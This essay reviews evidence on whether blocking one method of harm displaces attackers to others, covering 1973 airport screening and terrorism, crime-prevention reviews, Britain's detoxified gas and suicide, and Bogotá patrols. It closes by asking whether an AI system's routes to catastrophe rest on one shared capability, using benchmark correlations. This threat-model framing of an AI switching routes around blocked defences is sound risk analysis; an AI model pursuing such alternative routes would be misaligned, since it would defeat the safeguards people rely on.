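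In this model the defender prefers to make the defences public, since attackers can't be deterred by protection they don't know about. Another paper by Powell, *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), describes a situation where openness is more dangerous because only the defender knows which sites are weak, so spending heavily on one may reveal its weakness. The attackers in Bier's model already know how likely each attack is to succeed, so the spending doesn't reveal any weakness to them.

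Real attackers may be less observant and less willing to change their plans than these models assume. Bier's model also leaves out hackers who attack a secure system because it is secure. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) models attackers who are only partly strategic. How far a defender should concentrate on the most likely route then depends on how many attackers would switch, which can't be worked out from mathematics alone.

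## What terrorists did when one method was made harder

The best-studied case of attackers losing a method began on January 5, 1973, when the American government made airlines search every passenger and all hand luggage for weapons. American airports installed metal detectors, and most other countries gradually did the same. Hijacking a plane became much harder, but kidnapping, bombing and assassination did not. If attackers switch as easily as the proponents assume, those other attacks should have increased.

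### The fall in hijackings

Between 1968 and 1972 there were 124 hijackings of American airliners, including failed attempts. There was one in 1973 and ten more by September 1976. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, tried to work out how much of this fall came from the searches rather than from other changes. Armed marshals had been flying on some flights since late 1970, courts were sentencing hijackers to almost 30 years on average, and in February 1973 Cuba agreed to return or punish hijackers who landed there.

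Landes used data from the years before 1973 to estimate how hijackers respond to the risk of capture and the likely sentence. He then forecast that without the searches, and with the risk of capture still at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings than the 11 that took place, although the article's conclusion puts the upper figure at 67. The searches cost a net $194 million over the period, which Landes converted to between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented. That is the cost of preventing an attack only if the would-be hijackers made no other attacks instead. If half of them had turned to equally harmful attacks, the cost would have been twice as high.

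Landes also tested the idea that hijacking was a fad that would have passed anyway, using the number of hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. He estimated that a fad half as strong would have led to 19 to 23 fewer American hijackings in the peak years, while catching 80 percent of hijackers instead of 45 percent would have led to 68 to 78 fewer. Foreign hijackings are an imperfect measure of the fad, because foreign governments may have been tightening security at the same time.

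Landes's data cover only hijackings, so they can't show whether anyone switched to another kind of attack. But his description of the hijackers suggests that many had no reason to switch. In 1969, 96 percent of them were trying to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution, and kidnapping a diplomat would not have helped them get there. Late in 1971, a man using the name D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 in ransom money. Seventeen others tried to copy him and all failed, and a change to the aircraft's rear doors made the jump far more dangerous. People who wanted money could have turned to other crimes, but Landes didn't track whether they did.

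### Looking for the attacks that replaced hijackings

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined several kinds of attack together. They used quarterly counts from 1968 to 1988 of transnational terrorist attacks, which involve more than one country. They needed to know whether kidnappings rose after 1973 by more than earlier attacks would predict. Comparing the average number of kidnappings before and after that year would have been little help, because terrorism comes in waves and one kind of attack can lead to another.

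Their method, *vector autoregression*, predicts the number of each kind of attack in a quarter from the numbers of every kind in earlier quarters. They combined it with *intervention analysis*, which adds a variable for each policy. In a simplified version with two kinds of attack, the equation for hijackings is

hijackings this quarter = baseline + a × hijackings last quarter + b × kidnappings last quarter + c × detectors + chance variation

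where "detectors" is 0 until the end of 1972 and 1 from then on. Kidnappings have an equation of their own with the same terms. The computer chooses the values of a, b and c that best fit the record, and c is the immediate effect of the detectors.

The lasting effect can be larger. Suppose a is 0.5, b is zero and c is −3. The detectors prevent 3 hijackings in the first quarter and 4.5 in the second, because half of the first quarter's reduction carries over. The reduction eventually settles at 3 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 6 hijackings per quarter. If b is not zero, a change in kidnappings also affects later hijackings, so researchers can use the model to trace a policy's effects through several kinds of attack.

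Enders and Sandler found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, including kidnappings and *barricade missions*, in which attackers seize a building and hold the people inside. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) had already reported a similar shift from hijacking to other hostage-taking. This shift is plausible because a group that wants hostages to bargain with doesn't need to take them on an aircraft.

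The detectors also reduced incidents involving diplomats, which they were not meant to prevent. Criminologists call a fall in crimes that a measure did not target a *diffusion of benefits*. These incidents may have fallen because they were complements of hijacking, or because attackers thought the new security covered more than it did.

Enders has described the switch in much stronger terms. *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, Bocchino's profile of him for his university, reports that Enders found a one-for-one substitution into operations of similar complexity, such as kidnappings. On this account, the detectors reduced hijackings but not the total number of terrorist incidents, so the displacement rate was about 100 percent.

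The model behind that figure measures a lasting change that began in early 1973, but it can't identify the cause. If guerrillas somewhere began kidnapping more businessmen that year for unrelated reasons, the figure would wrongly include those kidnappings as an effect of the detectors. The counts also come from a database built on news reports, so more press coverage of kidnappings could look like more kidnappings. And the totals don't show whether the same people caused the fall in one kind of attack and the rise in the other.

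### Hijackers with different aims

Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, separated terrorists from other hijackers. Their main analysis covers 826 attempts around the world between 1947 and 1985. They counted a hijacking as terrorist if the hijackers used force or threats to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal. Of these attempts, 123 (about 15 percent) met the definition, and five of those began in the United States. Detectors at American airports therefore had very few terrorist hijackings to prevent.

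The analysis measures the time between successive attempts, which an effective policy should lengthen. The detectors, the agreement with Cuba and a requirement for police at every passenger checkpoint all took effect within about a month in early 1973, too close together for anyone to separate their effects. The table shows the published estimates as percentage changes in the rate of new attempts, with 95 percent confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

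| Hijackings | Attempts | Change after the 1973 measures | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| From American airports | 265 | −80% | −90% to −58% |
| From other airports | 556 | −48% | −65% to −22% |
| By non-terrorists | 700 | −63% | −74% to −47% |
| By terrorists | 123 | −47% | −76% to +17% |

Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but had no significant effect on those by terrorists. This seems to contradict Enders and Sandler. If terrorists kept hijacking as often as before, they weren't replacing hijackings with kidnappings, and the extra kidnappings need another explanation.

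I would not read the table that way, because its best estimate is that terrorist hijackings fell by almost half. With only 123 attempts, that fall was just short of statistical significance, and a fall of 49 percent would have been significant. Dugan and colleagues describe the evidence for a difference between the two groups as weak. Their data are consistent with both a large fall in terrorist hijackings and no fall at all, so they don't refute Enders and Sandler.

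The breakdown by motive raises a problem for the one-for-one figure. Most hijackers in these years were not terrorists, and those who wanted passage to Cuba had little reason to become kidnappers. If Enders and Sandler's count of hijackings included such people, part of the fall they measured did not come from terrorists changing methods. An equal rise in kidnappings would then mean either that the match was partly a coincidence or that the terrorists who switched carried out more than one kidnapping for each hijacking they gave up.

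The hijackers don't seem to have moved abroad either, since the rate of attempts from foreign airports fell by about half. That may be because those airports were also getting detectors, in which case we can't infer much from the drop about what happens when only one country protects itself.

Some people may have considered hijacking only because they saw others succeed, not because they were looking for a method. Dugan and colleagues found that attempts became more frequent after several successful hijackings close together. They also cite an earlier study by Robert Holden, who estimated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two more attempts on average, and that unsuccessful ones led to none. After the 1973 measures, the estimated chance that a hijacking from an American airport would succeed fell from 30 percent to 5 percent. With fewer successes to copy,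 some people probably never thought of hijacking a plane, so they had no blocked plan to replace.

### Following the groups that lost the method

A more direct test of displacement is to follow attackers who used a method before it became harder. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, did this for terrorist groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. They found a complex mixture of displacement and diffusion in the groups' methods, targets and weapons. Some alternatives became more common, as the proponents' argument implies, while others became less common even though the detectors did not block them.

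This design separates terrorists from people who hijacked planes to get to Cuba. It also comes closer to showing whether the same attackers switched methods, which worldwide totals can't show. We would expect mixed results if the groups had different aims, or if some of their other attacks had depended on hijacking.

One weakness of this design is that groups that had recently attacked aircraft were probably unusually active at the time, and many would have become less active even if airports had changed nothing. That decline could look like a diffusion of benefits and hide some displacement. The data also come from the Global Terrorism Database, which starts in 1970, so only three years of attacks before the detectors are available for judging what was normal for each group.

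The study is evidence against automatic switching, but not against switching in general. Its results differ from Enders and Sandler's partly because they studied all terrorism, including attacks by groups that had never targeted aircraft, while Hsu and Apel studied only groups that had. Both findings could be right, because new groups that might have taken up hijacking could have started with kidnapping instead, and they would appear only in the worldwide totals.

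### Stronger embassies and tougher laws

In a second case of physical protection, the United States strengthened its embassies against attack. Enders and Sandler found that in the long run this reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations. In *Game Theorist Describes Unintended Consequences of U.S. Counterterrorism Policies*, an article from the US National Science Foundation, which funded the work, Sandler says the additional assassinations targeted officials and military personnel outside the protected compounds.

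Switching was easy here because embassy staff have to leave the building. An attacker who wanted to strike at American officials could follow one home instead of storming the embassy and achieve much the same purpose. This would not have worked for an attacker who needed a building full of hostages to bargain with. The airport case also suggests that people switch when another method within their reach gives them most of what they wanted from the first.

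Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in their systematic review *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, reached a less favourable conclusion about embassies, finding no sign that fortifying them and protecting diplomats reduced attacks on these targets. The difference may come from how attacks were categorised. If guards prevent three embassy sieges and attackers assassinate three more diplomats elsewhere, the number of sieges falls by three but the total number of attacks on embassies and diplomats doesn't change.

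The legal and military policies in these studies did less. Sandler and colleagues found that international agreements against terrorism had no discernible effect. Enders and Sandler found that the Reagan administration's "get tough" policy had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests. The policy consisted of two laws passed in 1984 and the bombing of Libya in 1986. In the short term, the bombing led to the backlash that Bandyopadhyay and Sandler describe.

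One law does seem to have worked. In October 1970 Cuba made hijacking a crime, and Dugan and colleagues estimate that the rate of attempts to divert flights there then fell by about a third. Hijackers had gone to Cuba because they expected to be free when they arrived, so the law removed their reason for going. The Reagan laws and the international agreements threatened terrorists with punishment but left them the same methods and reasons to attack.

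Enders thinks governments should concentrate on the money, weapons and recruits that terrorists need for every kind of attack. Bocchino quotes him as saying that defensive policies "do little to thwart terrorism". His results give a reason to prefer such shared-cause measures, but evidence that terrorists got around metal detectors doesn't show that freezing their bank accounts would have worked better. The bombing of Libya was also meant to weaken terrorism at its source, and Enders and Sandler detected no lasting benefit from it.

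### How large the displacement was

Very few studies can help quantify any of this. A review by Lum and colleagues found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, of which 354 seemed to contain or discuss an evaluation of a policy. According to Mother Jones (2013), 80 of those could reasonably be called evaluations, 21 made at least a minimal scientific attempt to connect a policy with a result, and 10 met the review's standards. Three of the 10 were medical studies about bioterrorism, which left seven.

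Five of the seven studies dealt with airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention measures, gives the review's combined results. Tighter security reduced hijackings by about 6.25 per period and increased other outcomes, such as assassinations, bombings and hostage-taking, by about 6.8. Both changes were statistically significant, but the overall effect was not significant when the review combined hijackings with the other attacks.

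Taken at face value, these figures give a displacement rate of 6.8 ÷ 6.25, or about 109 percent. If the new attacks were as harmful on average as the hijackings, the detectors did slightly more harm than good. If they were half as harmful, the detectors kept about 46 percent of their apparent benefit.

The calculation is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that displacement is small. The 6.8 is an average across different outcomes, some of which overlap, because an assassination can also appear in a count of attacks that caused deaths. A net effect that isn't statistically significant could still be a worthwhile reduction or a serious increase. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they were largely analysing the same attacks and the same change in airport security. A mistake in dating that change, or another cause of kidnappings in the 1970s, could affect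 all four.

The rate also can't be generalised to all attackers. It combines hijackers who could easily take hostages elsewhere with others who had no use for a hostage on the ground, and a different mix would give a different rate. The attackers in the proponents' argument want a catastrophe and don't care how it happens, so the terrorists are a better comparison than the people trying to reach Cuba. But kidnapping and assassination were already familiar methods in 1973, and a group with the people and weapons for a hijacking probably had most of what it needed for a kidnapping. Because these conditions favoured switching, the response to the detectors can't be used to estimate how many attackers would switch to a method that required years of work or skills they didn't have.

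Incident counts leave out the harm done by each attack, which is the other quantity in the displacement formula. A hijacking usually endangered more people than a kidnapping, but many hijackings ended without a death, while an assassination by definition kills somebody. In NSF's article, Sandler says that attacking people instead of protected buildings may have led to fewer incidents with greater harm to people. He and Enders also attribute the growing deadliness of terrorism to the rise of religious groups and amateurs, so the change in methods can't account for all of it.

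The harm from a hijacking has also changed. Passengers on planes hijacked in the 1970s were mostly held hostage or taken to Cuba against their will, and the studies' estimates are based on hijackings like these. On September 11, 2001, hijackers used four airliners to kill almost 3,000 people. Under the aviation authority's definition, which Dugan and colleagues used for lack of a better one, all four hijackings would count as failures because the hijackers did not land or parachute to safety.

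## How often crime moves when one opportunity is closed

Most of the terrorism studies analysed the same change, the introduction of airline passenger screening in 1973. Criminologists have evaluated hundreds of other preventive measures, including locks, gates and police patrols. Critics of these measures often say that offenders will go elsewhere, so some evaluators checked whether they did.

An offender who loses an opportunity can change the place, time, target, method or type of crime, and criminologists call each of these changes displacement. A burglar whose usual street now has a patrol might move to the next street, wait until the officers have gone, pick houses without alarms, get in a different way, or take up shoplifting instead. Some criminologists add a sixth kind, in which the first offender stops but somebody else takes over the opportunity, as when a new dealer replaces one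 the police have arrested.

Displacement to another place is the easiest kind to study. Police records usually give an address, so researchers can compare the protected streets with those around them and with similar streets farther away. Displacement to another time is harder to study, because people who come home from holiday to a burgled house don't know which day it happened. To detect a change of method, researchers need to know how offenders carried out each crime. To detect a change in the type of crime, they have to guess which other types to check, and then decide how many pickpocketings are as bad as one burglary. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns in *The Evidence on Displacement* that some displacement is impossible to detect, because offenders may turn to crimes that seldom reach police records, such as shoplifting and internet fraud.

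An attacker who switches routes changes method, and perhaps the type of attack. These kinds of displacement matter most to the proponents' argument, and they are among the hardest to study.

### Why 26 percent is not a displacement rate

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of *situational* crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Many evaluators had looked for several kinds of displacement, or in several places, so the review covers 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of them and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police, breaks down 572 of the observations by kind:

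| What might have changed | Observations | Displacement appeared | Diffusion appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (35%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

Displacement and diffusion are equally common overall only because of the observations about place. In the other 300 observations, displacement appeared in 28 percent and diffusion in 17 percent. Only 49 observations concerned method, and few of those evaluators had designed their studies to measure changes in method reliably. The table is therefore much better evidence that burglars don't all move to the next street than that attackers don't change methods.

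Two reviewers judged whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement, so none of these percentages is a displacement rate, which is the share of blocked attempts that reappear. An observation counts the same whether two crimes moved or two hundred. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises readers to treat the results as a general guide. Suppose displacement appears in 26 of 100 projects. If every project blocks 50 crimes, and 10 reappear in each of the 26, the displacement rate is 260 ÷ 5,000, or about 5 percent. If the 26 instead block 500 crimes each, all of which reappear, while the other 74 still block 50 each, the rate is 13,000 ÷ 16,700, or about 78 percent.

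Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data for the reviewers to estimate the net effect. The reviewers compared the change in crime in the protected area with the change in the surrounding area, after allowing for the trend elsewhere. If burglaries fall by 50 in the protected streets and rise by 20 in the surrounding ones, while the trend elsewhere is flat, displacement has offset 40 percent of the reduction. Where displacement occurred in these studies, it was on average smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so the projects still reduced crime overall. These estimates are closer to what the formula for a closure's net benefit requires, but they cover only movement from place to place.

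Kate Bowers and two colleagues examined a scheme that stopped burglars from reaching the backs of houses, in one of the few careful studies of whether criminals switch methods (2004). Burglars began to break in more often at the front or by other routes. But the total number of burglaries in the area still fell substantially, so the switch in methods cancelled only part of the benefit.

### Patrols at hot spots

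Much of the research concerns *hot spots*, the small areas where a large share of a city's crime happens. *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) combined 16 studies of policing focused on particular areas. Crime fell significantly in those areas. The change in the surrounding areas was not statistically significant, though it leaned towards diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls nearby.

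Offenders might find it harder to leave a whole district than to avoid a patrol on one corner. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep, Weisburd and colleagues, 2014) therefore reviewed measures that covered larger areas than hot spots. Across the 20 studies it combined, crime fell on average, with no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits.

David Weisburd and colleagues designed a controlled study, published in 2006, specifically to look for displacement. Police in Jersey City, New Jersey, cracked down on street markets for drugs and prostitution, and the researchers monitored two surrounding areas. Crime did not move into those areas, and they shared some of the benefit. The researchers also interviewed offenders, which evaluators rarely do. Some said they had stayed where they were because other offenders controlled the alternative places and working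 there would be dangerous.

More recent studies of violent crime have similar results. In a Pittsburgh experiment reported in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), foot patrols reduced serious violence, car patrols had no significant effect, and there were weak signs that the benefits spread to nearby areas. In Dallas, according to *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable* (2025), violent crime fell by 11 percent in the targeted hot spots during the first year, with no sign that it moved elsewhere.

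This agreement rests on limited evidence. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) point out in *Place-based interventions at scale* that half of the hot-spot studies have fewer than 30 hot spots in each group. Some studies looked for displaced crime only within a block or two. Blattman and colleagues think that even when combined, the studies can't rule out large harmful effects on nearby streets. An evidence map by 3ie, an organization that promotes impact evaluation, gives its lowest confidence rating, "low", to the reviews by Bowers and colleagues and by Telep and colleagues. The reviews provide fairly good evidence that displacement is not normally complete, but they don't show that it is usually close to zero.

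### When Britain made domestic gas safe

The best-known evidence on switching between methods concerns suicide. Researchers study it as a test of whether people who lose access to one method still carry out the act, not as a kind of crime. Ronald Clarke, a British criminologist, began studying it in the 1980s because critics kept telling him that preventing one crime would only lead to another.

British household gas once contained poisonous carbon monoxide, which suppliers gradually removed in the 1960s and 1970s. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, report that suicides in England and Wales fell 35 percent, from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they continued to rise in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for 40 percent of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975. Clarke and Mayhew concluded that this was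 the clearest evidence yet that blocking opportunities does not cause displacement, even for deeply motivated acts.

Their numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Gas accounted for forty percent of the 1963 total, or about 2,300 deaths, which leaves about 3,400 by other methods. By 1975 deaths by other methods had risen to almost 3,700. The increase equals 10 to 15 percent of the fall in gas deaths, so there may have been some switching, though not much.

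Over a longer period, the increase looks larger. Lester, in *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, gives these figures for England and Wales:

| Suicides | 1958 | 1977 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| By domestic gas | 2,637 | 8 | −2,629 |
| By other methods | 2,661 | 3,936 | +1,275 |
| All | 5,298 | 3,944 | −1,354 |

The increase in deaths by other methods is now 48 percent of the fall in gas deaths. Part of that increase can't have come from people switching, because deaths by other methods had already risen by about 750 between 1958 and 1963, when gas deaths had fallen by only about 350. Neither 12 percent nor 48 percent is the true displacement rate, since nobody knows how many people would have died by other methods if the gas had stayed poisonous. If suicide was becoming more common for unrelated reasons, as it was in much of Europe, both figures exaggerate the switching.

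Substitution also varied by age and sex. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell among men and women of all ages as the carbon monoxide disappeared, while suicides by other methods generally rose, markedly in some groups. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, later found that a rise in drug overdose deaths partly offset the fall among women and younger men, while the rise among older men was modest.

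Critics of the claim that making gas safe prevented suicides also pointed to Scotland and the Netherlands, where the total number of suicides did not fall. Clarke and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, replied that suicide was already rising in both countries, which could have hidden the benefit. Lester, alone or with colleagues, re-examined both cases and found signs of switching to other methods in the Netherlands but none in Scotland.

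A broader comparison gives less support to the claim that nobody switches methods. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*, a systematic review, compares 13 countries that made domestic gas safer. Gas suicides fell in all of them. Suicides by other methods rose by 25 to 66 percent in eight countries, including Scotland, fell in Switzerland and Denmark, and did not change in the other three. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, an overview of several such reviews, reports the same pattern.

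Whether a rise of that size cancels the benefit depends on how common the blocked method was. If gas accounts for 40 percent of suicides, deaths by other methods have to rise by two-thirds (40 ÷ 60) to cancel the benefit of removing it. If gas accounts for only 20 percent, a rise of a quarter is enough. The same percentage rise in deaths by other methods can therefore accompany a large fall in total suicides in one country and no fall in another.

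Death records also leave out people who switched to another method and survived, so they reflect the displacement rate multiplied by the relative harm in the earlier formula, not the displacement rate alone. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* explains that the effect of restricting a method depends on how deadly that method and the alternative are, and on how strong the person's intent is. When Sri Lanka restricted pesticides, deaths by another method rose, but by much less than poisonings fell, so the total dropped sharply.

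Clarke and Mayhew reasoned that if opportunity decides whether people carry out an act as strongly motivated as suicide, it should matter even more for crime, since the motives for most crimes are weaker. But strong motives don't always last. Many suicidal crises pass, and someone who can't act during one may never want to again. An attacker who still wants the same thing next month has time to find another method. The gas case is therefore good evidence that many people don't switch when they lose an easy and familiar method, but weak evidence about attackers with lasting aims.

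### Property crime and violence in Bogotá

An experiment in Bogotá, Colombia, let researchers compare crimes with different kinds of motive. In 2016 the city worked with Blattman and colleagues to select 1,919 streets with security problems out of 136,984. The police increased patrols from 92 to 169 minutes a day for eight months on 756 of these streets, chosen at random. The city also chose 201 streets for better lighting and cleaning, and 75 streets received both measures. Because the police recorded the location of every reported crime, the researchers could look for changes on almost 78,000 other streets within 250 metres.

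The two measures together prevented an estimated 100 reported crimes on the streets that received them, but across the city reported crimes rose by about 800, or 2 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. In the final version of the study, Blattman and colleagues (2021) conclude that the measures could not have reduced total crime by more than 2 percent.

If these estimates were exactly right, about 900 extra crimes would have appeared nearby for the 100 prevented. Offenders who moved would be unlikely to commit nine times as many crimes as before. Much of the increase is therefore probably due to chance, since small errors add up quickly over tens of thousands of streets.

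The results by type of crime were more informative. Over the eight months, property crimes in the city rose by an estimated 990 and violent crimes fell by an estimated 177, including about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change was statistically significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive are more likely to move than crimes of passion. A thief who needs money can steal a phone two streets away, whereas someone who would have started a fight may calm down when a police officer walks past.

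This explanation would also fit the gas case, but the result may not be reliable. Zhong (2024), in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*, analysed the same data and reached almost the opposite conclusion. The standard test assumes that the patrols had no effect anywhere, so data that contradict this assumption could reflect either displacement or just an effect on the patrolled streets. Zhong designed a test for the effect on other streets alone and found displacement of violent crime but no significant displacement of property crime.

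Zhong's result isn't conclusive either. The finding on violent crime is significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and Zhong acknowledges that the method can be conservative, so it may have missed real displacement of property crime. The Bogotá experiment is therefore not strong evidence that lasting motives lead to more switching, though the idea is plausible.

### Why some people stop and others switch

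In a 1987 explanation of displacement, Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke argued that people choose particular crimes for what those crimes offer and demand, such as the reward, skill, effort and risk. They called these features *choice-structuring properties*. When one crime is blocked, another can replace it only if the two are similar in the features that matter to the offender. If offenders instead had a general drive to commit crime, blocking one crime would push them towards another.

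This would explain why some switches that seem obvious don't happen. When banks in New York and Los Angeles made cash machines more secure in the early 1990s, crimes at the machines fell and there was no sign that bank robberies rose, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Robbing a bank also produces cash, but it takes more nerve and planning than robbing one person at a machine. In Newport News, Virginia, police closed a street market for marijuana. None of its dealers were found at the market where people claimed they had moved, which sold heroin.

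Extra effort is enough to stop some people. After police action and street closures in a red-light district in London, many of the women gave up prostitution instead of moving elsewhere, because it was no longer an easy way to make money. When researchers asked burglars in the 1980s what they did after something prevented a burglary, 43 percent said they would look for another target. Some of the others took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day. They may have gone back to burglary later, and burglars may not describe their own habits accurately.

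Cornish and Clarke's account also explains diffusion of benefits. Offenders rarely know exactly where a patrol ends or which houses have new locks, so those who overestimate the protected area will avoid places that have no extra protection. An attacker who investigates the defences carefully is less likely to make this mistake.

The account fits organised, adaptable and strongly motivated offenders least well. Lack of skill may tie a single burglar to one method, but a gang can recruit someone who knows another. It can also divide the effort among its members and accept risks that would deter a casual thief. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects switching to be most common among career criminals, people with an addiction, and those who commit crime for money, especially if they already know other methods and have suitable targets nearby. Blattman and colleagues mention a study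 by Melissa Dell that found Mexican drug trafficking moved to nearby municipalities when enforcement increased. Traffickers have a lasting motive and an organisation that can change its routes, so they resemble the attackers in the proponents' argument more than shoplifters do.

The reviews can't show how often determined offenders switch to another opportunity, because most evaluators count crimes without knowing who committed them. A low average displacement rate among burglars, thieves and street dealers could hide a high rate in a small, determined group. That group might account for most of the risk of a catastrophe even if it barely affects a city's crime figures.

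Even determined offenders usually lose time when they switch, because they have to find new targets or learn new methods. The burglars who could no longer reach the backs of houses did not immediately start breaking in through the front.

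## How far AI attack routes depend on one capability

Step (2) of the proponents' argument holds that the routes depend on one shared capability, so an AI system able to take one of them could take most of the others. Similarly, burglars who could no longer reach the backs of houses could try the fronts, because both ways in take much the same skill. Some of the evidence on this claim comes from tests of many abilities at once, and some from attempts at tasks that resemble part of a route.

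### How test scores move together

Researchers compare AI systems using *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions or tasks in fields such as mathematics or programming. If all the scores depended on one general ability, the systems that did best on one benchmark would tend to do best on the others. A *rank correlation* measures this tendency. It is 1 if two benchmarks put the systems in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

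The research organisation Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair among 15 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A system's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a programming test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

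A correlation compares only two tests. *Factor analysis* takes all the correlations together and finds how few underlying abilities could have produced them. With a single ability, it assumes that

score on a test = loading × general ability + a part peculiar to that test

where the *loading* is how strongly the score depends on the general ability. If the scores are in standard units, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose three tests have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all three, since 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences between systems on that test (the *variance*) that the general ability accounts for. Here the shares are 81, 64 and 49 percent, or about 65 percent on average. A single factor can usually fit three tests, so real analyses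 need more.

*Principal component analysis*, a simpler method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance, without separating general ability from what is specific to each test. For the same three tests it would give about 76 percent instead of 65, so percentages from the two methods aren't comparable. Ruan and colleagues used it in 2024 to reduce benchmark scores to a few numbers and predict performance on other tasks from them. Kearns (2025) describes their method in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* and objects that its main component mostly measures the size of the system.

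Later analyses also found one dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) ran a factor analysis on 156 systems and 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75 percent of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used principal component analysis on 19 systems and five benchmarks and found that the first component accounted for 90 percent. In human intelligence tests, a single factor usually accounts for 40 to 60 percent.

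Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports only about half, from a wider mix of benchmarks that included video and computer use. It also reports a smaller second dimension, barely distinguishable from chance. Systems that scored high on it were good at tasks done autonomously on a computer but poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which is why the title refers to "Claudiness".

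### Release dates and short lists of tests

These percentages probably overstate how far the abilities depend on one another. Among children aged two to sixteen, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, although neither causes the other. Comparing AI systems from different years creates the same problem. One benchmark in Epoch AI's comparison covers systems from 2019 to 2025, and systems released six years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

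Researchers can correct for this by measuring how far each system does better or worse than its release date would predict, and then analysing those differences. Krakauer did so, as did Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, who analysed a leaderboard from July 2026:

| Analysis | Systems | Tests | Share for the main dimension | Share after allowing for release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Not reported |
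| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% | 59.6% |

Some of Zhu's 96 "systems" are the same AI model at different settings. The percentages are shares of the variance the tests have in common, not of all the variance. The fall of 15 points is very uncertain, since the 95 percent interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Haznitrama and colleagues took their scores from the same leaderboard as Zhu, so the close match between 75 and 74.5 percent is not independent confirmation.

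When Kearns controlled for the size of each system instead of its release date, the average correlation among 19 tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The number of abilities identified also depended on the statistical assumptions. In one analysis, a single factor accounted for 72 percent of what the tests had in common. When Kearns assumed that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as ability grows, the analysis instead produced two large factors, accounting for 41 and 37 percent.

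Correcting for release dates may, however, remove too much for the proponents' purposes. If every ability improves each year, whatever the cause, the routes will tend to open in the same period, which is most of what step (2) requires. The correction matters more for testing whether a single ability causes the improvement.

Using only a few tests also makes a single dimension appear to explain more of the variance, especially if the tests have similar content. Two of Krakauer's five tests are in mathematics, and the main component of any five tests would capture at least 20 percent of the variance even if the tests were uncorrelated. Some pairs of abilities barely correlate. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between a set of visual puzzles and a system's average on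 11 standard benchmarks. But they tested at most ten systems on the puzzles, so the true correlation could easily be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.7. Kearns had data on far more systems, and the lowest correlation was still only 0.11, between a test about sports and a logic puzzle about liars.

Krakauer also thinks the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the main component accounted for 92 percent of the variance among eight systems released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for 80 percent among the next seven and 64 percent among four released after that, when developers had begun building systems specialised in step-by-step reasoning. Krakauer accepts that four systems are too few to confirm the change.

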